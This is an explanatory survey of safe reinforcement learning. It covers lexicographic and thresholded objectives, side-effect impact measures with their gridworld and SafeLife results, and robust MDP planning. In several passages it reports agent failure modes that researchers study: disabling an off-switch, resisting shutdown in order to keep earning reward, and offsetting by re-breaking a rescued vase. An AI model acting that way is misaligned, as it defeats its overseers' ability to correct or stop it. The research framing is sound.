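An agent without a model has to learn by trial and error. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues develop two families of algorithms for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Algorithms in the first family estimate the value $Q_i(s,a)$ of each action separately for each objective. If safety comes first, let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions whose estimated safety value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best in state $s$. After receiving a task reward $R_1$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent updates its estimate for the task with a learning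 rate $\alpha$:

$$Q_1(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_1(s,a)+\alpha\Big[R_1+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q_1(s',a')\Big]$$

This is Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, except that the agent assumes it will take only safe actions later. It usually picks the best safe action for the task, but it sometimes acts at random to explore.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

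- The sets of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent discounts future rewards, or every policy eventually ends the task.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance $\tau$ is positive but smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in the same state.

The last condition is hard to check, because the agent doesn't know these gaps until it has learned the values. As written, it also excludes exact ties, which have a gap of zero. But under a strict order the task matters only when there are ties on safety, so the condition makes sense only if it refers to the smallest non-zero gap.

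A weaker result holds for any positive tolerance $\tau$. The agent's eventual loss on each of the first two objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which comes from the same geometric series as in lexicographic value iteration. With $\gamma=0.95$, a tolerance of 0.0001 on the probability of an accident could raise that probability by as much as 0.002.

The second family adjusts a policy's parameters directly. It improves the first objective, then improves the second while penalising any loss on the first beyond a small tolerance. In practice, it improves both together at different speeds, and each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives whose weights change during learning. Skalse and colleagues prove that this family has the same convergence guarantee as the single-objective algorithm it uses. For some algorithms, that guarantee covers only a local optimum, which may be far from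 the safest policy.

None of these results guarantees that the agent is safe while it learns. A robot would have to push the box over every rug repeatedly to satisfy the fourth condition of the first proof, so it should be trained in a simulator.

The experiments compared one value-based and two policy-based lexicographic methods with three methods that use fixed limits. Each method ran ten times in three simulated environments.

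- In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. All three lexicographic methods and two of the others learned fairly safe policies. The value-based method earned the most reward among these, while the policy-based ones reduced the cost further and earned less.
- In GridNav, an agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. The value-based method was the safest of all but earned no reward. The policy-based methods were about as safe as two of the methods with fixed limits and earned more than either.
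- In Intersection, a car crosses dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 per collision. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they all learned to earn more reward.

The safest agent in GridNav may have earned nothing because any trip across the grid involves some risk of slipping onto an unsafe square. Strict priority for safety then favours an agent that never sets off. A fixed limit could avoid this, but to set one, the designer would have to know what level of safety is possible. Skalse and colleagues consider it an advantage that their methods don't need this information.

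They also say that their methods fail gracefully in Intersection, because an agent that can't improve at safety at least improves at the task. This seems a bad way for a safety-first car to fail, since a driver who can't learn to avoid collisions should stop driving rather than get better at reaching the destination.

### Why thresholds can fail during learning

Strict priority avoids a problem that arises when an agent applies a threshold one action at a time. Suppose the robot passes two rugs on its way. Crossing each has a penalty of 8, going around either takes extra time, and the threshold for the whole trip is 12. At the first rug, crossing looks acceptable, because the robot could still avoid the second rug and finish with a penalty of 8. At the second rug, the remaining penalty is again 8, so the robot crosses that one too and finishes with a penalty of 16, which is over the threshold.

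The robot goes wrong because its learned values include only future penalties, not those it has already incurred. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, credit Vamplew and others with showing in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning fails when the first objective builds up over the course of a task. Side-effect penalties usually build up this way, so the method is least reliable when a designer puts safety first.

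Tercan and Prabhu add a second failure, which occurs when reaching a goal ranks above avoiding bad tiles. The agent gets a reward $R$ only at the goal. With discounting, only an action that leads straight into the goal is worth the full $R$. If the threshold is $R$, no action anywhere else meets it, so the agent ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every action is worth $R$ because the agent can always reach the goal later, so it has no reason to go there.

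Slack doesn't solve this either. In their small maze, the agent has to take a detour at the start, which lowers the value of its action from $\gamma R$ to $\gamma^3R$. When it is next to the goal, it must not turn back, which would lower the value from $R$ to $\gamma R$. A single slack $\delta$ therefore has to satisfy

$$R\gamma(1-\gamma^2)\le\delta<R(1-\gamma)$$

This is possible only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose values close to 1. With a higher $\gamma$, any slack that allows the useful detour also lets the agent keep turning back at the goal forever.

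One repair is to add the penalty so far to the state. At the second rug, the state then shows that the robot has used 8 of its 12 units, so the robot goes around. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate this with a driver who has a fixed budget for tolls, and prove that a suitable single reward then ranks trips in the same order as the threshold rule. Standard algorithms with convergence proofs can solve the resulting problem, but the number of states may grow a lot. If there are several ranked limits, the designer also has to find out how many the agent can meet together, starting from the top. That may mean solving a separate problem for each candidate set, and a learning agent may not be able to tell whether a problem is impossible or just slow to solve.

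Their main proposal changes the policy gradually, without using action values. It starts with the highest-ranked objective that is below its threshold and finds the direction of change, or gradient, that improves that objective fastest. If this direction would harm a higher-ranked objective, the algorithm turns it towards the higher objective's gradient until the angle between them is at most $90^\circ-\Delta$. With $\Delta=0$, the two directions could be at right angles, and a step of any practical size might harm the higher objective. A larger $\Delta$ gives more protection but slows progress on the lower objective. The algorithm stops when no suitable direction exists.

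Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, this improves the current objective without reducing the higher-ranked ones. The proof requires smooth, concave objectives, which roughly means that each has a single peak. A policy's value usually doesn't have this shape when the policy is a neural network, as it was in their experiments.

In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, seven of ten training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding the tiles second, only four of ten did. This is better than thresholded Q-learning, which fails completely in both settings. But the mazes were small, and a designer who needs dependable safety couldn't accept a method that fails in three runs out of ten.

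### Low-impact agents

These methods need a penalty for each side effect. Vamplew and colleagues instead derive one from the observed state of the environment, so that nobody has to list the harmful changes. Their measure is potential-based. In general, such a measure gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

$$R_2(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

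Suppose the potential is minus the number of dirty squares and there is no discounting. Dirtying a square subtracts 1 from the reward, and cleaning it adds 1 back. The total of these changes depends only on the first and last states, so the robot can't gain reward by making a mess and cleaning it up, and it doesn't need to remember past messes.

Vamplew and colleagues combined this reward with several lexicographic rules for choosing actions, and compared the agents with an ordinary Q-learning agent in several benchmark environments. To imitate a designer's mistakes, they gave the agents one reward function and judged them by another, which described the behaviour the designer actually wanted. They conclude that the potential-based reward is beneficial, but they found a problem with lexicographic rules when the estimated action values are noisy.

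Under a strict order, noise in the safety estimates could determine which action the agent chooses. Suppose two actions are equally safe, but the agent estimates their safety values at −0.02 and −0.01. A strict order would discard the first action even if it saved an hour, whereas the error would hardly change a weighted sum. If the estimates fluctuate during learning, the agent's choice could also switch back and forth.

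### When the risks are almost equal

Small differences are a problem for strict priority even without noise. Suppose one route has a 0.0100 probability of an accident and another has a probability of 0.0101. A planner with strict priority takes the first route, however long it is. This prevents an average of one accident per 10,000 trips, so if the first route takes an hour longer, preventing each accident takes 10,000 extra hours of travel. That might be justified if the accident would kill someone. But the planner would make the same choice if the detour took a year, or if the accident would only scratch a wall.

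The planner probably can't determine which route is safer either. If it estimated the risks from 10,000 trial runs on each route, there would be on average about 100 accidents on one and 101 on the other. Chance typically shifts the difference between these counts by about 14, so the planner would choose the wrong route almost half the time. It would need about two million runs per route just to reduce the standard error to the size of the expected difference. Errors in the model could easily be larger still, and the robot could take a very long detour to the more dangerous route.

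One answer is to set a threshold on risk. If the owner accepts any risk up to 0.02, both routes qualify and the robot takes the faster one. But the robot then ignores even large differences below the threshold, so it would accept a risk of 0.0199 instead of zero to save a single second. The original problem also returns at the threshold, where the robot would accept any delay to reduce the risk from 0.0201 to 0.0200.

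Setting a slack on safety requires less knowledge of which risk levels are achievable. With a slack of 0.0005, the robot may take any route whose risk is within 0.0005 of the lowest available. The owner can match the slack to the uncertainty in the risk estimates, so that the robot doesn't take long detours because of differences in risk it can't measure. But the robot may then miss real safety improvements smaller than the slack, and may use all of the slack for a trivial gain in speed.

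Small allowances on each action can add up, as with slack on the task. With $\gamma=0.95$, a slack of 0.0005 on every action could add as much as 0.01 to the total risk, roughly doubling it in this example. A single limit for the whole trip prevents this, but the best policy may then choose at random between a safer and a riskier route. Both kinds of slack still rely on the estimated probabilities, so an owner who doesn't trust them could plan for the worst case instead.

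## One reward with a weighted penalty for impact

Most of the planners described so far rely on someone to identify the harm, by writing a penalty or giving feedback. Another group of methods tries to avoid this by measuring how much the agent changes its surroundings, whatever the change is, and subtracting a multiple of that measure from the task reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for a list of everything the agent should leave alone.

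Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state representing what would have happened otherwise. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between them, and the weight $\beta$ ($\lambda$ in some papers) sets how much task reward the agent should give up to reduce that distance.

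The weight lets the agent make changes that the task requires. A robot can go around a vase that is on its shortest path across a room, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the value of the few seconds saved, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette. A fixed rule against irreversible changes would forbid breaking either.

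### How the baseline changes behaviour

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes the environment. But in a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, a customer will eat the dish at the end of the belt, which makes the starting state unreachable. An agent with this baseline may take the sushi off the belt to prevent that. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

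The inaction baseline is the state that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose its task is to save a vase that is about to fall off the belt. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent incurs a penalty as long as the vase is intact. It can avoid further penalty by offsetting, which means saving the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

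*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once for saving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To detect delayed harm, the planner also simulates what would follow if the agent took or skipped the action and then did nothing more. These simulations are called inaction rollouts.

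*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that stepwise inaction can fail too. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. With invented numbers, suppose each action lowers the reward by 1, a broken vase adds a penalty of 5, and no other changes count. The agent can open the door and leave, or open it, close it and leave.

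| Baseline | Cost if it leaves the door open | Cost if it closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 2 | 3 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, penalising losses | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, penalising any change | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 10 = 13 |

The agent closes the door only with the first baseline. With rollouts, it receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollouts simulate what happens if it then does nothing. Closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. If the measure counts every change, closing the door adds another penalty of 5, because it prevents the vase from breaking.

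In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues favoured stepwise inaction as the baseline, but in 2020 they recommended inaction since the start. To prevent harmful offsetting, they proposed rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent would lose reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in those states. Some tasks also never reach completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues consider the choice of baseline an unsolved problem.

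### Three measures of deviation

An early measure of deviation was how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It takes its maximum value after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages over all the states that the agent might want to reach. If $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor, then

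$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y)=\max_\pi E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\{\mathrm{Reach}(s';y)-\mathrm{Reach}(s;y),\,0\}$$

The measure counts states that are harder to reach than they would be from the baseline, but not those that are easier to reach.

The measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but the added penalty for each further vase shrinks quickly. Suppose a room has $n$ vases that the robot can break but not repair, and ignore everything else, including discounting. From the untouched room, the robot can reach all $2^n$ combinations of broken and intact vases. After it has broken $k$ of them, it can reach only $2^{n-k}$, so the measure equals $1-2^{-k}$. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human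 feedback, but this would require some of the work that the measure was meant to avoid.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set $\mathcal R$ of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each function $R_i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward that the agent could collect after taking action $a$. The agent compares this with the value of doing nothing, $\varnothing$:

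$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' units. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will make mistakes in the reward and correct them later. A correction does little good if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one.

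AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch loses no options, so a measure of losses alone would ignore it. Delays also affect the penalty. If shutdown is two steps away and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, then with $\gamma=0.996$ disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is 1. With rollouts, the penalty is much larger because the agent compares staying on with being shut down.

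The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues turns the penalty into a bonus. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do whatever task comes next. If $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state $g_i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that the best policy takes to get there, the bonus in state $s$ is

$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

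$D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues treat all goal states as equally likely. This bonus alone encourages interference, such as stopping a customer from eating sushi, because eaten sushi is no use for a future task. They therefore add an imaginary second agent, which has followed the baseline policy since the start and is now in state $s'$. The real agent gets the bonus for a task only once both agents have reached the goal, so the expected value becomes $E[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}]$.

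The slower of the agent and the baseline policy sets the bonus, so no policy can earn more of it than the baseline policy does. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to interfere, but this is proved only for deterministic environments, where the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. If a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone on that visit and avoid breaking the vase on the other nine. Krakovna and colleagues say this would require comparing the agent's behavior with what the visitor was going to do on that visit, and it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

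When the likely future tasks are known, a planner can account for them directly. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that has to clear a block out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts the block where the next task needs space, so the robot has to move it again. A planner that includes the expected cost of future tasks puts the block somewhere harmless at a small extra cost.

### Tests in small gridworlds

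All three measures were first tested in grids that each had one obvious side effect. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in each grid, with 20 random seeds per combination of baseline and measure. In a grid where the agent can push a box aside or trap it in a corner, the penalty based on returning to the baseline failed with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility succeeded there with every baseline, but agents trained with either measure and the starting-state baseline took the sushi in another grid. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both measures worked in all three main grids. However, the researchers chose each weight by checking a hidden score that included the harm, and a designer couldn't do that without having foreseen the harm.

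In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP and relative reachability on five grids. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. With 30 random auxiliary rewards, a perfect model and rollouts, AUP passed all five tests. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would have passed with AUP's baseline and a penalty on every change. The results are therefore stronger evidence for those two design choices than for using goals instead of states.

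The 2020 tests of the future-task reward included two harder grids based on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The agent had to collect coins without getting boxes stuck. The table shows the average number of harmful events per episode. "Exact" agents stored values for every state, while "network" agents estimated them with a small neural network.

| Reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box trapped | Two-box Sokoban | Three-box Sokoban |
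|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for being able to return failed in Sokoban because collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost the bonus and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task, a rule that doesn't require knowing the harm. But the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, and the network agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no bonus.

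### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent builds or removes patterns of cells and then leaves through an exit. The board also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the task reward. Disturbing one cell can set off changes that spread far across the board.

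Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing where the green cells are after the agent's run with where they would be without the agent. They average each side of the comparison over 1,000 successive states to reduce the effect of chance. They warn against training agents on this score, because it is meant to test whether an agent avoids harm that its designers didn't specify.

The baseline agents learned to play well but caused a lot of damage. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped on static boards. A weight of 1 gave the best balance, though safety was still poor. With larger weights, the agents tended to do nothing. On boards with spawners, which produce new cells at random, the same penalty encouraged the agents to destroy the spawners. In a test where the agent only had to find the exit, even mild penalties almost completely prevented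 it from doing so and made it no safer.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximise that number, which was the only auxiliary reward. For the rest of its training, the AUP penalty was calculated from the values it had learned. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

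| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier boards | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns with random spawners | 111% | 39% |

On boards with spawners, these results are much better than those of the starting-state penalty, which penalises the agent for every changed cell and usually left it with no reward. On two of the static tasks, however, the starting-state penalty led to less damage than AUP, but also less reward. AUP was also sensitive to its settings. Surprisingly, four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than one, and the agent stopped moving when the penalty weight was large enough. Most of the tests used the same eight boards for training and evaluation, although AUP also reduced side effects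 when every episode had a new board.

Later work hasn't extended these measures far beyond games. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) continued the work in SafeLife. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as usable only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because agents in open-ended settings can't observe the full state.

### Effects on other agents

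Reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can still do. Suppose the box-pushing robot leaves a heavy box in a doorway. It can push the box away whenever it likes, so it loses almost nothing, but its owner can't get through. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues address effects on other agents. One way to include these effects is to let the deviation measure range over people. If $V_j(s)$ is how well person $j$ can do from state $s$ and $w_j$ is that person's weight, the measure becomes

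$$d(s;s')=\sum_j w_j\max\{V_j(s')-V_j(s),\,0\}$$

The robot is now penalized for blocking the doorway, but it needs an estimate of what each person wants and can do. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent assume that others share some of its own rewards, which works only to the extent that their interests resemble its own. Other agents can also make harm less serious. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that one agent might reverse another's side effects, as when a cleaning robot washes the rug, though most research has considered a single agent.

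*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on agents built from large language models that do favours for each other, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty relied on somebody having already identified the harm, so the result supports penalties in general rather than impact measures that work without a list of harms.

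### Objections and replies

Impact measures can penalise good effects and tolerate bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 5 kg of oxygen an hour and another, equally productive, releases 4 kg of poison. With any positive weight on the penalty, the controller chooses the poison, unless the weight is so large that it shuts down the plant. A controller that discovered how to capture carbon dioxide for free would also have a reason not to.

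One option is to penalise only losses, as relative reachability does, but this won't help if losing poison counts the same as losing clean water. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also aims to penalise only negative effects, by comparing the imagined value of an action with that of doing nothing. The designer can also choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value, but this again requires someone to specify the values correctly.

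Another approach is to infer people's preferences from the agent's starting state. Turner and colleagues describe this method, which Shah and colleagues published in 2019. If a room contains intact vases, the people who live there must have gone out of their way to avoid them, so the agent should too. The method can therefore treat vases, which people have protected, differently from dust, which they haven't. But it needs a set of state features, and Krakovna and colleagues expect it to make the agent interfere when the environment changes by itself, because it relies on the starting state.

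Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when the agent has to act continuously. If a car's controller does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats adds no harm, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the baseline should represent what happens by default and doesn't have to be safe, but this doesn't solve the coffee problem. A baseline of following the road would solve it, but the approach works in general only if someone can define an equivalent baseline for every task.

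In a chaotic environment, any action can lead to a very different state. A high penalty weight then stops the agent from moving, while a low one may allow real damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. SafeLife's score uses a similar comparison, but only for testing.

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. In the 2019 AUP experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unreachable, so the net reward for reaching it was $1-\lambda$. With any weight above 1, the agent never finished its task. Turner and colleagues propose starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that a step of fixed size could jump from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm, skipping the safe values in between.

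*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a more systematic approach. It allows any scoring function in place of AUP's values and adjusts the weight while the agent operates, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but it requires someone who can recognise those outcomes when they happen, and it does not rule out a first occurrence.

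### Which faults of a model the measures tolerate

Impact measures are meant to handle rewards that are missing a term. None of them needs a penalty for dirtying the rug, as long as the state records whether the rug is clean. The robot can't clean the rug, so once it is dirty, the robot can no longer reach many states and goals.

If the state doesn't record whether a rug is dirty, a clean rug and a dirty one look the same, and all three measures give a deviation of zero. The SafeLife agents could see the green patterns even though their task reward ignored them, so their success doesn't show that AUP can protect something the agent has no information about.

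Wrong transition probabilities matter most when the agent computes the measure from a model. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pull a box out of a corner, the robot will underestimate the harm of pushing it there. The 2018 version of relative reachability learned which states the agent could reach, but it used a perfect model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. It also assumed that actions have deterministic results. The planning version of AUP also depended on a perfect model.

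Other versions learn from experience. In 2019, an AUP agent without a model passed four of the five tests, failing the off-switch test because it couldn't simulate the delay. The future-task agents estimated the effects of doing nothing from times they had done nothing, and their results were similar to those from an exact model. Learning avoids the model's errors only if the agent practises in the real environment or an accurate simulator, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP can make serious mistakes during training. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask its designer what to do when the penalty is high, which would rely less on the penalty's exact value.

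## Planning for the worst case and asking before acting

A robot that plans a route around a rug relies on estimates that may be wrong, such as how often a corridor is blocked or how much the owner minds dirt. Most of the planners described so far use one best estimate of each. A more cautious planner keeps every model it can't rule out and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It can also ask a person before acting, and the answer may rule out some of the models that predict the worst results.

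### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of possible ones. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the robust return of a policy as its expected return under the worst member of the set. The planner looks for the policy with the highest robust return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ V^{\pi,P}(s_0)$$

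This is like a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the transition probabilities that are worst for it. Suppose route C in the earlier example, which takes 18 steps around the rug, is sometimes blocked, and a blockage adds 12 steps. The robot knows only that the probability $q$ of a blockage is between 0 and 0.5. The expected length is $18+12q$, so the opponent picks $q=0.5$, and the worst-case expected length is 24.

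The planner often builds the uncertainty set by estimating the transition probabilities from data and including every distribution within some distance of the estimate. An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition function, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of doing no worse than its computed worst case.

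For an arbitrary set, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a model with one rewarding state. The opponent keeps the agent away from that state for as long as possible, which may mean leading it through every other state exactly once before it returns. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

Planners avoid this difficulty by assuming rectangularity. In its strongest form, the opponent chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains, whatever it chooses elsewhere. If $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of possible distributions for action $a$ in state $s$, the worst-case Bellman equation is

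$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Value iteration still works, and each round still shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, but each round also requires a minimisation for every action. There is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Under a weaker form of rectangularity, the opponent chooses separately for each state but not for each action. The best policy may then have to randomise.

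Rectangularity can make the planner too pessimistic. Suppose the floor slopes left or right, but the robot doesn't know which. A left slope would make the box hit one vase on its path, and a right slope would make it hit another further on. The floor slopes only one way, so the box can hit only one vase. But a rectangular opponent can tilt the floor left at the first vase and right at the second, so the planner prepares for both to break.

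Letting the opponent choose separately for each action can also hide the value of learning. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After each visit to either state, it returns to the start. With $\gamma=0.95$, choosing by coin toss each time guarantees an expected discounted total of 4.87, while a policy that remembers the first result and chooses correctly from then on guarantees 9.27. If the opponent can choose separately for each action, it makes both lead to the state with reward 0, so both policies have a worst-case total of 0.

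### When caution about the task increases harm

Suppose the task comes first, with a slack of 8 steps. The fastest route, A, takes 10 steps, so the robot may take up to 18. If its model assumed that route C was never blocked, the robot would take route C and leave the rug clean. A robust planner compares worst-case lengths, so it rejects route C, which can take 24 steps. The best single route is B, with a penalty of 12. If the robot may randomise, it can take route B on 60% of trips and route C on 40%. This averages 18 steps in the worst case, which is within the limit, and has an expected penalty of 7.2.

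So planning for the worst case has made the rug dirtier. A robust planner is conservative only about the quantities it applies the worst case to, which here is the number of steps. If safety came first, uncertainty about the corridor wouldn't change the route, because route C has no penalty whether or not the corridor is blocked. The planner could also ask the owner whether the corridor is clear. If the owner confirms that it is, the worst-case length falls to 18 and route C is available again.

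A designer who wants caution about harm has to apply the worst case to the side effect as well. This gives a robust constrained MDP. With the task first, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}C_2^{\pi,P}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}C_1^{\pi,P}(s_0)\le C_1^{\text{rob}}+\delta$$

where $C_1^{\text{rob}}$ is the lowest worst-case task cost that any policy can achieve. With this limit, the planner would still reject route C in the example. Greater caution about harm doesn't help when caution about the task has already ruled out the harmless route. The owner would have to allow more slack or measure the task cost with a best estimate instead of the worst case.

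The problem is also harder to solve than an ordinary constrained MDP. The two maxima may occur at different transition functions, so the task-first planner's linear program no longer applies. Lagrangian methods usually rely on strong duality, meaning that the best penalty for breaking the limit gives the same optimal value as the limit itself. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proposes a learning method that doesn't need this property. The method allows any uncertainty set for which the agent can compute worst-case values, but that computation is NP-hard for arbitrary sets.

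Uncertainty about the penalty adds another difficulty. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy can be NP-hard when rewards and transitions are both uncertain and rewards depend on the next state, even if the opponent chooses separately for each state. A penalty of the form $R(s,a)$ avoids this problem, but a penalty that depends on where the box ends up may not.

### Worst case, regret and average

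The worst case isn't the only way to choose between possible models. If $J_k^{\pi}$ is the cost of policy $\pi$ in model $k$ and $J_k^{*}$ is the lowest possible cost in that model, a planner could minimise any of these:

$$\max_k J_k^{\pi},\qquad \max_k\big(J_k^{\pi}-J_k^{*}\big),\qquad \sum_k w_k J_k^{\pi}$$

The first is the worst-case cost. The second is the maximum regret, or the most the planner could lose by not knowing which model is true. The third is the average cost, where $w_k$ is the probability of model $k$ given the evidence so far.

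Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the owner minds dirt, and there is an 80% chance that the owner doesn't. If the owner doesn't mind, the penalties of 20 for route A and 12 for route B disappear. Each step and each unit of penalty adds 1 to the cost. Suppose also that the average value of $q$ is 0.25. The first two columns of numbers give the cost as $q$ goes from 0 to 0.5.

| Route | Cost if the owner minds | Cost if not | Worst case | Maximum regret | Average |
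|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 26 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 16.4 |
| C | 18 to 24 | 18 to 24 | 24 | 14 | 21 |

Each criterion selects a different route. Planning for the worst case selects C, because it ignores the chance that the owner doesn't mind. C could waste 14 steps if the owner doesn't mind, so minimising regret selects B. Optimising the average selects A, which is the fastest route but has a 20% chance of upsetting the owner.

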